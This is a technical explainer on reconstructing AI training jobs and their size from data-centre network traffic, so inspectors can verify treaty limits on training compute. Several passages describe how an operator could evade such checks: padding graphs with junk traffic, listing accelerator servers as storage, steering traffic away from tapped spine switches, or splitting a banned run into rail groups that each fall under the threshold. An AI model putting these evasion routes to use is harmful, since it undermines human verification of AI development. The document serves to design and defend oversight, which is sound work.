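# Reconstructing AI job boundaries and size from data-centre network traffic

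## The network inside an AI cluster and what an observer can record

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs specialised for AI arithmetic. Accelerators training the same model exchange data constantly and in regular patterns. A log of how much data each accelerator sent to each of the others can therefore show which ones work on the same job, even to someone who never sees the model, the code or the training data. Cloud companies already use such logs to find faults in their customers' training jobs, and some researchers hope to use them to check compliance with AI treaties. An inspector would use the traffic records from a hall of accelerators to work out which ones belong to the same job and how many each job uses.

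An agreement that limits training would quickly raise the question of where a job begins and ends and how large it is. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Other proposals go further. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that would let chips run existing models but not do large-scale training.

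Limits of this kind apply to a run, not to a building, and a building can hold many runs. For example, 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. That speed is roughly 40 per cent of the chip's peak, the rate that *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives for the training of Meta's Llama 3. If all 1,000 chips train one model, the run is right at the threshold for the ban. If they work as 125 separate jobs of eight accelerators, each job uses 8 × 10²¹ operations and needs no permission, although the total electricity bill could be much the same.

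*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Network traffic is relevant to both, because a declaration such as "these chips ran 125 small jobs" is partly a claim about which chips exchanged data. The paper includes devices that intercept traffic between chips as one of six possible layers of verification. It also lists an open problem: how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the workload its owner claimed.

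### From the chip to the spine switch

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta that use a common arrangement. Each server holds eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which exchange data through a switch chip inside the server. A group of accelerators connected by very fast local links like these is called a scale-up domain. In Meta's clusters each domain is a single server, but in newer systems such as NVIDIA's NVL72 a domain has 72 accelerators and fills a rack.

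Data leaves a server through a network card. AI servers usually have one card per accelerator, and the card can read and write the accelerator's memory directly, without involving the server's main processor. A network observer sees the card's address, so an endpoint in a traffic log usually corresponds to one accelerator. The cards plug into leaf switches, which plug into spine switches that carry traffic between larger groups of servers. At Meta, a rack holds two servers and a pod holds ten racks, with 160 accelerators in total, and traffic between pods has to go through the spine switches. Within a pod, accelerators in the same position in their servers form a "rail" and connect through the same leaf switches. Together, the leaf and spine switches form the scale-out network, which runs on InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, or on a variant of Ethernet. Meta's servers also have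 a separate front-end network for storage and scheduling.

The scale-up links inside a rack are much faster than network links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note of April 2026, puts the internal links of an NVL72 rack at 130 terabytes a second in total, or about 1.8 terabytes a second for each accelerator. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 gigabytes a second, about 1/36 of the per-accelerator figure. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest data exchanges inside the scale-up domain whenever they fit, and that traffic never reaches a leaf switch.

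In Google's clusters, by contrast, TPU v5p chips link directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and one pod contains 8,960 of them, according to Kokolis and colleagues. A very large job can run within one pod without using a scale-out network.

### Why accelerators exchange data, and when

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training needs four to ten times that much memory, because the accelerators must also hold intermediate results. These estimates come from *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows training data from text to network packets. One accelerator doesn't have enough memory to train such a model, and the work would take years even if it did, so engineers split the job across many accelerators.

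Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the accelerators run a batch of text through the model's layers. In the backward pass they compute the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. Then they update the parameters and start the next step. The four main ways to divide this work among accelerators each produce different network traffic. Avesani and colleagues work through most of them with a toy model of 128 million parameters and 12 layers on eight accelerators. The model is tiny by current standards, but the proportions of traffic are still informative.

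Data parallelism gives every accelerator a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. At the end of the step, the accelerators add up their gradients so that every copy applies the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, which leaves every accelerator with the same total. An all-reduce is a collective, an operation in which a whole group combines or redistributes data. The payload is as big as the model, 256 megabytes in the example, but it moves only once per update.

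The software determines which accelerators exchange data during an all-reduce. In the common ring method, each accelerator passes pieces of the data to the next one around a circle. With p members and a payload of M bytes, each member sends 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes, so with eight accelerators and a 256-megabyte payload, each sends 448 megabytes. A tree method moves the same total number of bytes, but up and down a hierarchy, so some members have more partners than others. The timing can also vary, because many engineers save memory by storing only a slice of the model on each accelerator and reassembling it when needed. The fullest version, ZeRO-3, adds transfers before the forward and backward passes and raises the volume to about one and a half times that of plain data parallelism.

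Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and puts each on a different accelerator. The traffic is point-to-point, with one stage sending its results to the next during the forward pass and receiving gradients back from it during the backward pass. In the example, each boundary between stages carries about 50 megabytes in each direction per batch. Engineers normally split the batch into smaller pieces so that the stages can work at the same time, which makes the transfers smaller and more frequent without changing the total.

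Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so that several accelerators share each large matrix multiplication. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For 12 layers, that makes 48 all-reduces of about 50 megabytes per batch, with one every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Only very fast links can keep up, so engineers usually confine tensor parallelism to a scale-up domain. As a result, an observer at the switches often can't see the job's busiest traffic.

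Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or a fragment of one) to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. When the experts are on different accelerators, the tokens have to travel to them and back. Each trip is an all-to-all, a collective in which every member may send different data to every other member. Each layer requires two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With eight accelerators, each accelerator sends about 175 megabytes per layer across all four. The amounts vary with the text, because they depend on which experts the tokens are sent to.

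Large training jobs mix these methods, and their traffic patterns overlap. Traffic reaches the scale-out network in bursts, with quieter stretches of computation between them. Avesani and colleagues recorded data-parallel training on a cluster of up to seven servers with tcpdump, a standard packet-capture program, and could pick out the bursts in which the accelerators synchronised gradients. These bursts took up 15 per cent of each step with two accelerators and about 24 per cent with seven. The researchers knew what job they had started, but an inspector would have to recognise the pattern without that knowledge.

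### From flow records to a communication graph

Network operators keep flow records, log entries that each describe one transfer, but rarely keep every packet. In *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a fault-diagnosis system for a commercial training platform, each record contains the source and destination addresses, the start time, the duration, the number of bytes and the switches along the way, but nothing about the model or the data.

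Suppose four servers, A, B, C and D, have one accelerator each. A, B and C train the toy model together by data parallelism, passing gradients round a ring from A to B to C and back to A. Each of the three sends 341 megabytes per step, by the ring formula, and D sends nothing. If a step takes one second and the log has one record per step for each sender, a typical record might give source A, destination B, start time 12:00:00.7, duration 27 milliseconds and size 341 megabytes.

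To get a flow matrix, the observer picks a time window and adds up the bytes for each ordered pair of endpoints. Entry (i, j) is the number of bytes that i sent to j. After one minute, or 60 steps, the matrix in gigabytes looks like this:

| From \ To | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 0 |
| C | 20.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The communication graph shows the same information visually. Each endpoint becomes a node, and each non-zero entry becomes an edge, here an arrow with a weight of 20.5 gigabytes. The result is a triangle and a separate dot. The job boundary separates endpoints that belong to a job from those that don't. Here it runs around the triangle, so the job's extent is three accelerators.

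D is harder to interpret because its row in the matrix is all zeros whether it is idle or running a job that fits on one server. The gap in the inspector's knowledge would be much larger if that row represented eight or 72 accelerators instead of one.

### Three meanings of "job"

The word "job" can refer to a scheduler's allocation, a coupled group or a training run. At Meta, a scheduler called Slurm makes the allocation. Users submit a request, and Slurm reserves all the accelerators for it at once. Kokolis and colleagues counted about 7,200 such requests a day on the larger cluster. Slurm can interrupt a job after two hours to make room for a more urgent one, and no job may run longer than seven days.

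A coupled group is a set of accelerators that cannot proceed without one another's messages. The members of an all-reduce are one example, because none can finish the sum until all have contributed. That is why, as Kokolis and colleagues note, the failure of a single component can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

A training run is all the computation that contributes to one model's final weights. It can outlast any one allocation. Duan and colleagues report that Llama 3 trained for about 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Under a seven-day limit like the one on Meta's research clusters, a run of that length would need at least eight successive allocations. Kokolis and colleagues call such a chain of scheduler jobs a "job run". One allocation can also contain several training jobs. On the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied, customers rent machines and may start several jobs on them, and the provider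 doesn't know how many or on which machines.

Traffic can show the coupled group directly, at least where the group extends beyond one scale-up domain. Jiang and colleagues rely on the fact that, on their platform, only GPUs in the same training job exchange traffic with each other. But the platform's customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. A government hiding a banned run might send junk data between unrelated jobs, or route the real exchanges some other way. The log also shows only that endpoints exchanged data, not that they depended on it, though dependence is a fairly safe inference when the same endpoints exchange the same volumes at every step for days.

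The scheduler records the allocation in its database, which belongs to the party under inspection. To identify the training run, which is what a treaty would limit, an inspector has to piece groups together. If one group stops and another takes over, the second has to load the weights that the first saved, normally over the storage network. An inspector who watches only the traffic between accelerators would miss that transfer.

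### Where to attach a tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. Cankaya compared possible tap locations, assuming that the operator and the inspector distrust each other. Traffic between accelerators may go up to any level of the switch hierarchy before coming back down, so a tap in that part of the network records only traffic that reaches the tap's level or higher.

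| Tap point | What it sees | What it misses | Cost of parts, as a share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre edge | Commands, code, user requests, results | Exchanges between accelerators | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Datasets read, weights loaded, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) written | Exchanges between accelerators | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Between racks or larger units | Gradient all-reduces, and pipeline or expert traffic that crosses that level | Traffic that stays inside the rack or unit | About 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |
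| Within a rack | Tensor-parallel traffic and other local exchanges | Links that bypass the tapped switch or cable | No estimate |

Tapping the edge of the network costs little because little traffic passes through it. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model at full load sends out less than one gigabit a second. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the parts for a 200,000-GPU site would cost $885,000, against about $9.3 billion for the site. However, an edge tap does not help group GPUs into jobs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed one that would make it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret workload, but they state that it does not directly prevent the workload.

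Cankaya gives two figures for the cost of tapping the storage network, 0.3–0.5 per cent in the main text and 0.6–0.75 per cent in an appendix. The parts listed in the appendix cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a 256-GPU unit worth $12 million, which supports the lower range. Replacing optical parts that don't suit tapping would add about $40,000.

Taps between racks matter most for reconstructing jobs, but the volume of traffic there makes recording difficult. The links that join one 256-GPU unit to the others can carry about 200 terabits a second. Cankaya's design puts a passive splitter on every fibre, which diverts 5 or 10 per cent of the light. A selector connects one fibre in 256 at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. The parts cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's cost. Tapping links lower in the network hierarchy costs more, partly because many short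 links use a type of fibre with too little light to spare.

Cankaya proposed random sampling to check the contents of a few transfers against what the operator had declared, using hashes (short digital fingerprints) in place of most of the data. Grouping endpoints into jobs doesn't require the contents, but it does require a record of every pair of endpoints that exchanged data. Jiang and colleagues use a full minute of flow records, which they collect by having the switches copy the relevant parts of packets to a server. In that minute, Cankaya's selector would monitor each fibre for about a quarter of a second. Sampling would still detect a run that repeats the same exchanges for weeks, but it might miss a short job. Inspectors could collect records from the switches instead, as cloud providers do, but in a treaty setting the switches belong to the party under inspection, which could make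 them omit some of the traffic.

Most links inside the rack are copper, and splitters don't work on copper. Cankaya sees two options that would need the manufacturers' help: a modified switch chip that copies traffic out, or an extra signal-repeating chip in the cable, which delays every message by about 60 nanoseconds. Either would take at least a year before production could start. Meanwhile, the amount of computing that splitters can't observe is growing. Cankaya expects that NVIDIA's planned 576-accelerator rack could, on its own, train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. Google's TPU pods present a similar problem on a larger scale, because their optical links have almost no light to spare for a splitter.

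These costs cover only the parts, not the guards, cameras and seals that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. The parts may also be scarce. Cankaya estimates that monitoring the traffic between accelerators worldwide would take about 390,000 of the optical selectors. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and forecasters expected a little over 50,000 a year by 2029.

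## Building the flow matrix and the communication graph

The four-server example had one network card per server, one record per step and no unrelated traffic. In a working data centre, the inspector starts with millions of packets a second from many jobs. The inspector has to collect them, match their addresses to cards and servers, add up the bytes for each pair of endpoints, discard traffic unrelated to training, and decide how many bytes count as an edge. Mistakes at any of these steps add or remove edges, and a single wrong edge can merge two jobs.

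### Collecting packets and identifying endpoints

A switch can copy the headers of every packet to a collector (mirroring) or copy only a random selection (sampling). Jiang and colleagues used mirroring, but sampling produces much less data. Hornsberger and Kamisetty (2026) describe a feature of Arista's switches that builds flow records for AI traffic from packets sampled at a rate the customer chooses. With sFlow, a widely used sampling standard, the switch sends the collector the start of each sampled packet, which is 256 bytes by default on Nokia equipment. A full 400-gigabit link carries about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes a second. Mirroring 256 bytes of each would produce 3 gigabytes a second, while sampling one packet in 10,000 would produce 0.3 megabytes a second.

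Many Ethernet AI clusters use RoCEv2, a protocol that lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory. Its packets have ordinary IP addresses and a port number, 4791, that identifies the protocol. They also carry a transport header. *Export of RoCEv2 BTH Using IPFIX* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format for exporting the header's fields, which include the operation type, the logical partition of the network, the connection number on the receiving card, and a sequence number that helps detect lost or duplicated packets. A basic flow matrix needs only the IP addresses and packet lengths. Phaal (2018) posted a one-line sFlow collector rule that selects traffic to port 4791 and adds up the bytes for each source and destination pair.

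That rule would fail in some clouds. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault-finding system for an Alibaba platform with more than 40,000 GPUs, where customers train models in containers (isolated software environments). To keep customers apart, the platform wraps each customer's packet inside another packet (a technique called VXLAN). The outer packet uses a different port, so a filter that checks only the outer headers would discard all the training traffic. The inner headers end about 104 bytes into the packet, so a 256-byte sample includes them.

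The collector must then match each address to a physical card, and the match changes over time. At peak hours, Alibaba's platform creates about 2,000 containers a minute, and more than half of them last less than an hour. A cloud provider has its own table of which card used which address and when. In a treaty inspection, the operator would supply that table and could falsify it. The inspector could check it against the cabling, because packets from a card must enter the network through the port where it is plugged in.

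A network card can carry traffic from more than one accelerator. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how NCCL, the library that runs collectives on NVIDIA GPUs, divides each collective into parallel channels, each of which can leave the server through a different card. In some servers with two processors, NCCL also uses the network cards to send data between two GPUs in the same server. In these cases, the records still identify the right server, but not always the right accelerator.

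The collector also has to avoid counting a packet more than once. A packet that passes through a leaf, a spine and another leaf can produce three records, so the collector should count only the one from the sender's leaf.

### Choosing the time window

The window has to be long enough to include every kind of exchange the job makes. Liu and colleagues say a typical training step takes about 30 seconds and ends with the data-parallel all-reduce, so a ten-second window could easily contain pipeline traffic but no all-reduce.

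Jiang and colleagues tested time windows of different lengths on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, for which they knew the correct answers. Their software labelled each communicating pair as data-parallel or pipeline. Its first pass labelled 96.0 per cent of pairs correctly from one minute of records and 99.6 per cent from ten minutes. A second pass, which relied on data-parallel accelerators forming closed groups, raised the figure to 100 per cent for every window length.

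Very long windows cause a different error. If a server works on one job in the morning and another in the afternoon, a matrix for the whole day connects the two jobs through that server. Short windows avoid this, and large jobs usually last long enough to appear in many of them. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese cluster with about 800 GPUs, most jobs finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6 per cent of those on 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week. An inspector can therefore build a matrix for each minute and look for edges that persist from one matrix to the next. The first few minutes of a job may be misleading, because a large job's containers can take up to ten minutes to start on Alibaba's platform. Training methods that rarely synchronise would need longer windows.

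A traffic matrix built over any time window omits the order of events. Troch, Lahmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flux* that a matrix records how much data each pair exchanged but not which exchange had to finish before another could begin. The inspector should therefore keep the time-stamped records as well as the matrix.

### Removing storage and management traffic

Leaving storage traffic in the graph can join every job in the building into one, because a single storage server may exchange data with all of them. A separate storage network, like the one in Meta's clusters, avoids this. Where storage and training share a network, the port number isn't enough to separate their traffic, since storage systems use RoCEv2 too. The collector then needs a list of the storage servers' addresses. Inspectors would have to verify that list physically, because an operator could hide an accelerator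 server by listing it as storage.

Monitoring tools add their own traffic. Liu and colleagues' system sends small test messages between the cards in a customer's job, including many pairs that exchange no training data. These messages stay within the job, so they add edges to the graph without changing the job's boundary. Scheduler and health-check messages can cross job boundaries, but the collector can remove them by address or by their small size.

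### A job with 512 accelerators

Liu and colleagues give the example of a 512-GPU job with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism of eight each. It occupies 64 servers with eight GPUs each. Tensor parallelism stays inside each server. Each of the eight copies of the model is a pipeline of eight servers, with one stage per server.

Accelerators exchange data over the network only with accelerators in the same position in other servers. Position 1, for example, has 64 accelerators, one in each server. In each pipeline stage, the eight accelerators that hold copies of the same parameters form a ring with eight edges, so the eight stages have 64 data-parallel edges. Each pipeline has seven boundaries between consecutive stages, so the eight copies have 56 pipeline edges. The total is 120 edges for position 1 and 960 for all eight positions. The 512 accelerators form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 possible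 pairs, of which only 0.7 per cent have an edge.

Suppose the model has 110 billion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes. Each accelerator holds 1/64 of the gradients, about 3.4 gigabytes, so by the ring formula it sends 6 gigabytes to its neighbour per step. Suppose also that each of the eight copies of the model processes 32 pieces of text per step, with 4,096 tokens per piece and 10,240 two-byte values per token. Each pipeline edge then carries about 2.7 gigabytes in each direction. The flow matrix has one large entry for each of the 512 ring edges and two for each of the 448 pipeline edges, which carry traffic both ways, for a total of 1,408.

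Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured traffic like this on 64 GPUs. They trained the same 39-billion-parameter model with two different parallelism settings. The two runs had different patterns of communicating pairs, and each matched the pattern expected from its settings. In the models they studied, which had up to 145 billion parameters, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 per cent of the bytes. The flow matrix misses these bytes when they stay inside servers.

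Their measurements also show some traffic between the first and last pipeline stages, because both stages synchronise the tables that turn tokens into numbers. In the 512-accelerator job, this would add 64 light edges. Some engineers give each accelerator several separate groups of layers, as in the GPT-3 tests on the SAKURAONE cluster. The last stage then passes data back to the first, and the same 64 edges become heavy.

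The graph changes more when NCCL replaces the ring with two overlapping trees, as it does for some operations. A tree with eight members has seven edges, so two trees have at most 14. Trees also make the volumes uneven. *Snoopie* (2026), which demonstrates a communication-tracing tool, shows eight GPUs in one server performing an all-reduce with a ring and with a tree. All eight handled nearly equal amounts of data with the ring, but the two at the ends handled less with the tree. NCCL chooses between the methods partly by the size of the operation, so one job may use both.

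An all-to-all among eight members has up to 28 edges, one for each pair. Liu and colleagues report that a typical GPU in their 512-GPU example has nine active destinations. That number fits seven data-parallel partners plus two pipeline neighbours, so they appear to have counted every pair in a data-parallel group, not just neighbours in a ring.

| Traffic between servers | Edges | Share of possible pairs |
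|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce and plain pipeline | 960 | 0.7% |
| The same, with first and last stages connected | 1,024 | 0.8% |
| Double-tree all-reduce and plain pipeline | Up to 1,344 | 1.0% |
| All-to-all within each data-parallel group, and plain pipeline | 2,240 | 1.7% |
| All-to-all among all 64 accelerators of each stage, sent directly, and plain pipeline | 14,784 | 11.3% |

For mixture-of-experts models, Li and colleagues found that the second all-to-all in a layer reverses the first, so the traffic between two accelerators is about equal in both directions over a whole step. The traffic also becomes more even across pairs as training proceeds, so the graph's edges may be patchier early in training.

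Some networks can remove the edges between accelerators. With NVIDIA's SHARP technology, the switches add up the gradients, so each accelerator exchanges data with a switch. The inspector would then have to infer the group from the accelerators that use the same switch operation.

### Deciding what counts as an edge

The final step is to set a threshold, in bytes per window, below which the inspector ignores a pair. In the 512-accelerator job, a one-minute window contains two steps, so the ring entries are about 12 gigabytes and the pipeline entries about 5.4 gigabytes. There are also tiny entries in the opposite direction to the ring traffic because, as Hu and colleagues explain, the receiving side sends short control messages to signal that it has room for more data. At 100 bytes for every 512 kilobytes of data, these messages would add up to about 2.3 megabytes a minute.

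Any threshold between 10 megabytes and 5 gigabytes gives the same 960 edges. The only complication is the light connections between first and last stages, which would carry about 250 megabytes a minute with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A threshold of 1 gigabyte would then remove them, but the job's boundary would stay the same because the pipeline already connects those stages.

Jiang and colleagues use no threshold. Any flow between two GPUs puts them in the same group, so a single junk transfer would merge two jobs. With a higher threshold, merging jobs would take more junk traffic, but more slow communication would go undetected. A threshold of 100 megabytes a minute would miss pairs that exchange up to 1.7 megabytes a second, and at that speed the 6-gigabyte transfer in each step would take an hour.

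### What sampling misses

A 6-gigabyte transfer in 4,096-byte packets consists of about 1.46 million packets, so a switch that samples one packet in 10,000 collects about 146 samples. The collector multiplies the sampled bytes by 10,000 to estimate the total. The typical random error is about 1/√146, or 8 per cent, which is small enough to tell a heavy edge from a light one.

A 1-megabyte transfer has only 244 packets. The chance that the switch samples none of them is (1 − 1/10,000)²⁴⁴, or about 98 per cent. But a pair that exchanges 1 megabyte every step has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once after 123 steps, or about an hour with 30-second steps. In general, a pair needs to exchange about 123 megabytes within the window for a 95 per cent chance of appearing, so a lower threshold makes little sense at this sampling rate.

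Sampling exaggerates control traffic because it selects packets rather than bytes. The 2.3 megabytes of control messages in the example are split into about 23,000 very small packets, which produce as many samples as 94 megabytes of data. A collector that counted samples without checking packet lengths would report edges where almost no data flowed.

### When a tap sees only some of the paths

Two endpoints on different leaf switches can usually reach each other through any of several spine switches. An inspector might be able to tap only one spine switch, and what the tap records depends on how the network divides traffic among the spine switches.

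Conventional Ethernet assigns each flow to a single path calculated from its headers, so a tap on one of 16 spines would record some flows completely and capture none of the others. By default, NCCL spreads the data for each partner over two sets of connections. If the network treats these as two flows and assigns their paths independently, the chance that both miss the tapped spine is (15/16)², or about 88 per cent.

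Newer AI networks increasingly use packet spraying, which sends successive packets of the same flow over different paths. In *FlowPulse*, a method for detecting faulty links, Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a pair exchanges d bytes, and f of the s spines have a failed link to either end, each working spine carries d/(s − f) bytes. With 16 working spines, a tap on one of them would record 375 megabytes of a 6-gigabyte transfer. Even if the tap sampled one packet in 10,000, it would collect about nine samples per step. Spraying therefore lets a tap on one spine detect almost every heavy edge that crosses the spine layer.

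The inspector needs to know which links have failed to estimate the full volume. If a pair cannot use one of the 16 spines, each of the other 15 carries 400 megabytes, and multiplying by 16 would give 6.4 gigabytes instead of 6. Krebs and colleagues found that their formula closely matched a simulation of a network with 32 leaf switches and 16 spines. They gave the measured traffic priority, because other traffic changes how the switches divide the packets. They also assumed that the switches had not been tampered with, but an operator under inspection could program the leaf switches to keep a hidden job's traffic off the tapped spine.

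### What encryption hides

Encryption affects the graph only if it hides the addresses, and that depends on where in the network it takes place.

| Where encryption takes place | What a tap can still read | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| In the training software | All network headers, packet lengths and times | None |
| Just above the IP layer (for example, IPsec in transport mode) | IP addresses, packet lengths and times | Edges remain, but the collector can't filter by port or connection |
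| In a tunnel between servers or gateways | Addresses of the tunnel's two ends, packet lengths and times | All endpoints behind one end of a tunnel become a single node |
| On each link separately (for example, MACsec in a routed network) | Hardware addresses of the link's two ends, packet lengths and times | No edges, only the traffic on each link |

Cloud operators can largely ignore the last row. With link encryption, each switch decrypts the packet, reads the addresses and encrypts it again, so the switch's own flow records are complete. But an inspector who relies on an independent tap can't read the IP addresses. A treaty could require operators to leave them unencrypted on the tapped links, which would reveal which machines exchange data but not the data itself.

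### When only link totals are available

Some inspectors might have only byte counts for each link, because the traffic is encrypted or the operator refuses to share more. The link totals are related to the flow matrix by y = Rx, where x lists the unknown traffic for every ordered pair of endpoints, y lists the measured total for every link, and R gives the fraction of each pair's traffic that crosses each link. With 512 endpoints there are 512 × 511 = 261,632 unknowns, but the cards provide only 1,024 totals, one for sending and one for receiving on each card.

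Many different matrices therefore fit the same totals. Suppose that endpoints A, B, C and D each send 10 gigabytes and receive 10 gigabytes in a minute. A and C could be one job and B and D another, with each pair exchanging 10 gigabytes in each direction. Or all four could be one job, passing data round a ring from A to C to B to D and back to A. Each endpoint's totals are the same in both cases. If A and B are on one leaf switch and C and D on another, the traffic between the leaves is also the same, at 20 gigabytes each way. Counters on individual spine switches can't distinguish the two cases either if the network sprays packets evenly, because every spine carries an equal share of the traffic in both.

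The totals determine which cards exchanged data with each other only in special cases, such as when just two cards send or receive anything. Otherwise the inspector needs an extra assumption. Engineers who estimate traffic on internet backbones often assume that every source spreads its traffic over all destinations in proportion to how much each receives. In the four-endpoint example, this would put 3.3 gigabytes on every possible connection, and the inspector would infer one job even if there were two. The assumption suits AI training badly because most pairs of accelerators exchange nothing.

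The engineers who ran the SAKURAONE cluster could not attribute the byte counts from their switches to individual jobs, even though they had no reason to distrust anyone. While they measured a job on 32 servers, another job on six servers was using the same part of the network and inflating the totals. Their card counters, read once a minute, also averaged out bursts that lasted less than a second.

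More frequent counts provide some of the missing information, because accelerators that work together tend to send data at related times. Liu and colleagues infer which pairs of cards exchange data from each card's throughput, measured once a second. But they start with a list of the cards in each job, which is what an inspector would be trying to find.

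## Rail-optimized networks and the placement of jobs

In the 512-accelerator job, each accelerator sent data over the network only to accelerators in the same position in other servers. Many AI clusters are wired to suit this pattern. In a rail-optimized network, every accelerator in position 1 connects to one set of leaf switches, every accelerator in position 2 connects to another set, and so on. A cluster of eight-accelerator servers therefore has eight rails. Spine switches join the rails, so any accelerator can still reach any other. The wiring and the operator's choice of servers for each job determine how much of the job's traffic an inspector can record and how many pieces the job appears in.

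### How a message gets from one rail to another

Suppose accelerator 1 in server A sends data to accelerator 1 in server B. The data leaves through A's first network card, passes through a leaf switch on rail 1 and arrives at B's first card. If the data is for accelerator 4 in server B, the direct route is longer, running from A's first card to a leaf switch on rail 1, up to a spine switch, down to a leaf switch on rail 4 and into B's fourth card. The flow record gives A's first card as the source and B's fourth card as the destination, so the communication graph gains an edge between cards on different rails.

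In 2022 NVIDIA added another route, called PXN, to its NCCL library. Accelerator 1 in server A first writes the data into the memory of accelerator 4 in the same server, over the fast local links. A's fourth card then sends the data through a leaf switch on rail 4 to B's fourth card. The message avoids the spine, where other traffic might have slowed it down. The flow record lists A's fourth card as the source and does not show accelerator 1, which produced the data.

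PXN also combines up to eight messages for the same destination into one. In an all-to-all between two eight-accelerator servers, 64 pairs of accelerators exchange data across the network, but with PXN the log contains only the eight pairs that share a rail. In the 512-accelerator job, PXN would cut the densest all-to-all pattern from 14,784 edges to 2,240. NVIDIA measured all-to-all operations running more than twice as fast with PXN, so operators have a good reason to use it.

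Liu and colleagues rely on this behaviour at Alibaba. Before a training job starts, their fault-finding system removes every pair on different rails from its list of connections to test, which shortens the list by seven-eighths. Over six months the system still found 99.3 per cent of network failures. This is indirect evidence that training jobs on that platform rarely send data between rails.

### The traffic of Megatron models

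The best-known analysis of traffic on rails, *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023), is now fairly old. It calculates how much data each pair of accelerators would exchange, using the published settings of four GPT-style models trained with NVIDIA's Megatron software. The models had between 146 billion and 1 trillion parameters and ran on up to 3,072 accelerators, in servers of eight.

More than 99 per cent of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Tensor-parallel traffic, which stayed inside the servers, made up over 75 per cent of the bytes. For the largest model, each pair that communicated exchanged about 300 gigabytes if both GPUs were in the same server, and about 6 gigabytes if they were connected across the network. None of the network traffic had to cross a spine switch. Li and colleagues later measured a similar pattern on real hardware.

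The calculation assumed that engineers had chosen the best way to divide each model, and it covered only dense models, which have no separate experts. For mixture-of-experts models, Wang and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, each on its own accelerator. They assumed that tokens spread evenly over the experts, so every accelerator exchanged data with every other. Most of those exchanges were between different rails and would normally have gone through the spine.

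Wang and colleagues proposed removing the spine switches between rails and forwarding the traffic between rails through the servers, as PXN does. Let x be the number of accelerators per server, y the number of servers, D the data that each pair exchanges, C_S the speed of the network and C_F the speed of the local links. The all-to-all takes x(y − 1)D/C_S over the network, and forwarding adds y(x − 1)D/C_F. When x(y − 1) and y(x − 1) are similar, the slowdown is about C_S/C_F, or 8.2 per cent for A100 servers and 11.2 per cent for H100 servers. All-to-all traffic made up only 27 per cent of the model's total traffic, so the whole job would slow down less.

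An operator can therefore keep even a mixture-of-experts job within its rails with little loss of performance. An inspector could use edges between rails to tell that two rails belong to the same job, but a competently run job may not produce any.

### One job in eight pieces

Without edges between rails, the 512-accelerator job appears in the communication graph as eight disconnected groups of 64. The tensor-parallel traffic that joins them never leaves the servers. An inspector who counted each group as a job would make a false split, reporting one job as several.

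This error could hide a violation of a limit on training. On a rail-optimized network, the run on 1,000 H100s that reached the draft treaty's threshold for a ban may appear as eight groups of 125. Each group would perform 1.25 × 10²³ operations, which the draft treaty would allow with approval and monitoring.

The usual remedy is to join groups that occupy the same servers. To do this, the inspector needs to know which cards share a server and would have to verify that from the cabling or the servers themselves.

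### Placing the job on servers

The same job can produce very different network traffic depending on the server layout. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, simulated inference on 32 accelerators in six server layouts. One layout had no external network, so a job that sent data through switches in the other five would have left no flow records there.

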